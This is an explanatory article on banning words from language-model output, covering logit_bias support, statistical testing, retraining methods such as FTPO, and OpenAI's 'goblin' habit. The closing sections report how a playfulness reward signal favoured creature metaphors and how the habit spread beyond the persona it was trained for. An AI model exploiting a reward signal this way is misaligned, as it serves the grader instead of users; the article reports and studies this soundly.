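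With many hosted services, only a trial can show whether a ban works. Schmalbach found one host of the open model GPT-OSS that accepted a `logit_bias` of −100 and ignored it. A host of a Qwen model advertised the `logit_bias` parameter but rejected every request that used it. Nine OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 Chat to GPT-5.6 Luna, also rejected it. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, listed 115 models with support for `logit_bias` in July 2026, but the host that receives the request may ignore the bias unless the user turns on `require_parameters`.

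### Searching the text

The text search should ignore capitalization and cover the word's other forms, common misspellings, and versions with hyphens or spaces between the letters. It should also remove invisible characters, which can split a word without changing how it looks.

A whole-word search returns fewer false matches than a substring search, but it misses more of the text the ban was meant to prevent. Paech and colleagues match whole words in their sampler, so a ban on "cat" doesn't match "cation". When testing a ban, it makes sense to run both searches and read the matches that only the substring search finds.

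The prompts matter as much as the search. One set should come from real use, and another should make the banned word the obvious choice, because ordinary prompts may never do so. Paech and colleagues asked for a 500-word story that used the banned phrase exactly three times. They wanted the model to write the phrase when explicitly asked, whereas a firm hiding a client's name would want the ban to hold against the same kind of prompt.

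### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the banned string appears in a fraction p of all outputs. The probability that n independent outputs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible is the p for which this equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is an upper bound with 95% confidence.

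| Clean outputs | Upper bound on the rate | Possible occurrences in 50,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 4,750 |
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 |

Even if 1,000 test outputs don't contain the banned word, a service that sends 50,000 answers a month could still print it 150 times a month. If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain no occurrences 37% of the time. Finding one occurrence in n outputs raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate to about 4.7/n.

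The bound assumes that the test outputs are independent and resemble those in actual use. A hundred answers to each of ten prompts give good evidence about those ten prompts but little about any others. The bound also doesn't apply when users deliberately try to extract the word.

A small test can easily miss a model's habit. In April 2026, users noticed that OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, and data from LM Arena, a site where people compare models, supported this. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about an hour of failed attempts to get the models to use the word in single-turn chats, with and without OpenAI's own instruction against it. Since the word didn't appear even without the instruction, the test couldn't show whether the instruction worked.

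### Logging the removed probability

With an open model, the user can compute the removed probability from the raw logits. In Hugging Face's library, these logits don't include temperature scaling, according to the forum thread *Obtain raw logits before decoding scaling is applied*. To find how much probability the mask removed at a temperature other than 1, the user has to divide the logits by that temperature before applying softmax.

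Adding up the removed probabilities gives the average number of times the sampler would have picked the banned token at those positions. If the probability was 0.9 at two steps and close to zero everywhere else, the total is about 1.8. A total near zero means the mask hardly did anything, so the output can't show how the model responds to the ban.

The steps where the mask removed the most probability are the best places to start reading. A user may find that the model spelled the word with other tokens there, or that the sentence went on to say something different. The prompts that led to these steps are also good ones to keep for later tests.

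### Comparing task scores

The test tasks should resemble the model's actual work, because general benchmarks can miss most of the damage. Paech and colleagues used two methods to retrain Gemma 3 12B to avoid 8,000 overused words and phrases. One was direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a model to prefer one continuation over another. The other was their own method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), which they designed to change fewer logits.

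| Gemma 3 12B | Patterns removed | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 88.8% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 83.4% | 88.9% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 81.4% | 86.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

After DPO, the mathematics score fell by only 2.4 points, but the score for long stories fell by almost half. Language models graded the writing, and Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the test with human readers.

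Detecting a small change in accuracy takes many tasks. Suppose that on a test of 200 tasks, a model with the ban fails 12 it used to solve and solves 4 it used to fail, so accuracy falls by 4 percentage points. If the ban made no difference, each of those 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. When tokens are sampled at random, some results change between any two runs, so it helps to run the model twice without the ban and count those changes.

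### Counting paraphrases

If the aim is to remove an idea or a habit, the user has to count how often it still appears when the model uses different words. The user should define the idea before looking at the outputs, for example as "compares a technical problem to a creature", and then mix outputs generated with and without the mask so that the judge can't tell which is which. The examples given to the judge shouldn't all contain the banned word, or the judge may look for the word instead of the idea.

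A language model can do most of the counting if people label a sample of perhaps 100 outputs and compare their labels with the model's. If a ban shortens the text, counting occurrences per thousand words corrects for the difference in length.

Suppose the judge finds the idea in 40 of 100 outputs without the ban and in 30 of 100 with it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points either way, so the ban may have had no effect. To detect a difference of that size reliably, the user would need about 350 outputs in each condition.

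### What each remedy guarantees

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Can it allow legitimate uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mask | the model never generates the banned ID | no |
| Mild bias | the token's odds fall by a fixed factor at each step | when the token is likely enough |
| Instruction | nothing | yes, if the model judges correctly |
| Filter after generation | no listed string reaches the reader | only through rules written in advance |
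| Retraining | nothing beyond what tests show | often |

For a client's name, the filter is the most important of these. It searches the finished text, so it works with any model and however the name is split into tokens. If it runs last, it also covers text that the application adds. After a match, the software can retry or return no answer. A filter still misses paraphrases and any spelling that isn't on its list, and it delays the output. Adding a mask may reduce retries. Samplers that backtrack after a match avoid regenerating the whole text.

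An overused adjective doesn't justify such strict measures, because an occasional use does no harm. A mild bias or an instruction may be enough.

### How a mild bias performs

A mild bias lets a word through when the alternatives are much less likely. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural" 0.0005. Their sampler cuts the probability of "Tapestry" by a factor of 100, to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely. The sampler drops every candidate less than a tenth as likely as the best one, so it picks "Tapestry". At a somewhat higher strength, the sampler removed 90% of the banned patterns from ordinary stories but still allowed them when the prompt asked for them.

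A bias that covers thousands of tokens needs this tolerance. Cohen and colleagues trained one set of biases to improve accuracy, and it made 5,602 tokens less likely. These included first names such as " Alice" and " Kevin", which often came with invented details. A mask on those tokens would also have prevented the model from naming Alice in a problem about her.

In July 2026, Schmalbach tested a bias of −8 on a list of words typical of AI prose. DeepSeek V4 Flash edited eight AI-written articles, once with the bias and once without. The originals contained 264 of the listed words, and the versions edited with the bias contained 180, about a third fewer.

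This is surprisingly little, because at a temperature of 1 a bias of −8 divides a token's odds by about 3,000. A token would need an original probability above 99.97% to still be sampled more than half the time. The task may explain this, since the model was editing text that already contained the words, and copying makes them very likely. The model may also have used tokens that weren't on the list.

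The bias also caused errors. One article lost the word "appears", which turned a cautious claim into a definite one, and in another, "That detail matters because" became "That details why". Schmalbach accepted six of the eight biased articles and seven of the eight edited without the bias.

That difference is a single article, so it can easily be chance. The test covered only one model on one host, with one rewrite per condition. The figure of a third comes from a comparison with the originals, so ordinary editing may have removed some of the words. In other tests, strengthening the bias from −4 to −12 didn't consistently remove more of the words.

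Schmalbach also tried instructing GPT-5.6 Sol not to use 93 listed words. The words appeared 11 times in five articles written without the instruction and once in five written with it, but two of the five written with it lost or changed information. The model and articles differed from those in the earlier test, so the result doesn't show which method is better.

### Turning off em dashes by instruction

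In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would avoid em dashes when users asked it to in their custom instructions, which apply to all their chats. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, the chatbot had previously ignored such requests.

Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* notes that the default didn't change, so ChatGPT still used em dashes unless a user told it not to. Some people replied to Altman with examples of dashes that appeared despite the instruction. heise online's *Sam Altman* quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT is "better at not using em dashes".

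A personal setting lets each user decide whether to avoid dashes, and an instruction can allow a dash in a quotation. Masking every token that contains a dash would be more reliable but couldn't make that exception.

### Retraining a habit away

Retraining changes the model itself, so the new behaviour remains when someone runs the model with different software. Retraining works better for changing habits than for removing secrets, because people can often still recover facts that a model was trained to forget.

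FTPO, the method from Paech and colleagues, trains the model at the point where a banned pattern would begin. In one example, the text stops after "Once upon a time, Princess". The model would continue with "Elara", a name that Gemma 3 12B uses about 85,000 times as often in its stories as people do in their writing. Training lowers the logit of "Elara" relative to alternatives such as "Nadia" and "Freya" until the alternatives lead by a set margin. A penalty keeps the logits of all other tokens close to their original values.

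The margin limits how much the method can remove. In one test, FTPO with its usual settings removed 85% of the patterns and left writing quality unchanged. With the margin effectively switched off, it removed 98%, but the quality score fell from 68 to 20 and the model ended up repeating single words. On Llama 3.3 70B, which was more easily damaged, Paech and colleagues retrained only the output table and removed 66% of the patterns.

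### OpenAI's goblins

A model can pick up a verbal habit in training, and banning the word may be the wrong response. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. After the release, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, usually in metaphors.

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that most mentions of goblins came from a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, mentions also rose by 737% under the "Quirky" personality compared with GPT-5.2, and by 64% under the default one. They fell only under "Efficient" and "Professional".

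The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had used in reinforcement learning to teach the Nerdy style. It scored the model's answers for playfulness. When OpenAI compared answers to the same task, the signal tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Reusing the model's answers as training data probably reinforced the habit, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

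Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this kind of spread on a small scale in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two open models to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", then tested them under other prompts.

| Model and training | Goblin mentions under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary training | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, with original answers mixed in | 62.7% | 4.0% |
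| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with original answers mixed in | 64.7% | 5.4% |

For the second and fourth rows, Zhao and colleagues added answers that the original model had written without a system prompt. This kept most of the habit within the context where the model had learned it. However, they taught the habit with example answers, while the habit in OpenAI's model began with a reward.

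OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding assistant. Willison (2026) quotes the line, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. According to a report quoted on Slashdot, the line appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, and the prompts for earlier models don't contain it. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the line.

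A token mask couldn't have made that exception. With every token for "goblin" masked, Codex couldn't have written the word in a fantasy game's dialogue or correctly copied a variable called `goblin`. Masking all the creatures on the list would also have blocked an answer about pigeons in a city park. And since the reward had favoured creature metaphors in general, masking only "goblin" would probably have led to more metaphors about other creatures, such as gremlins.
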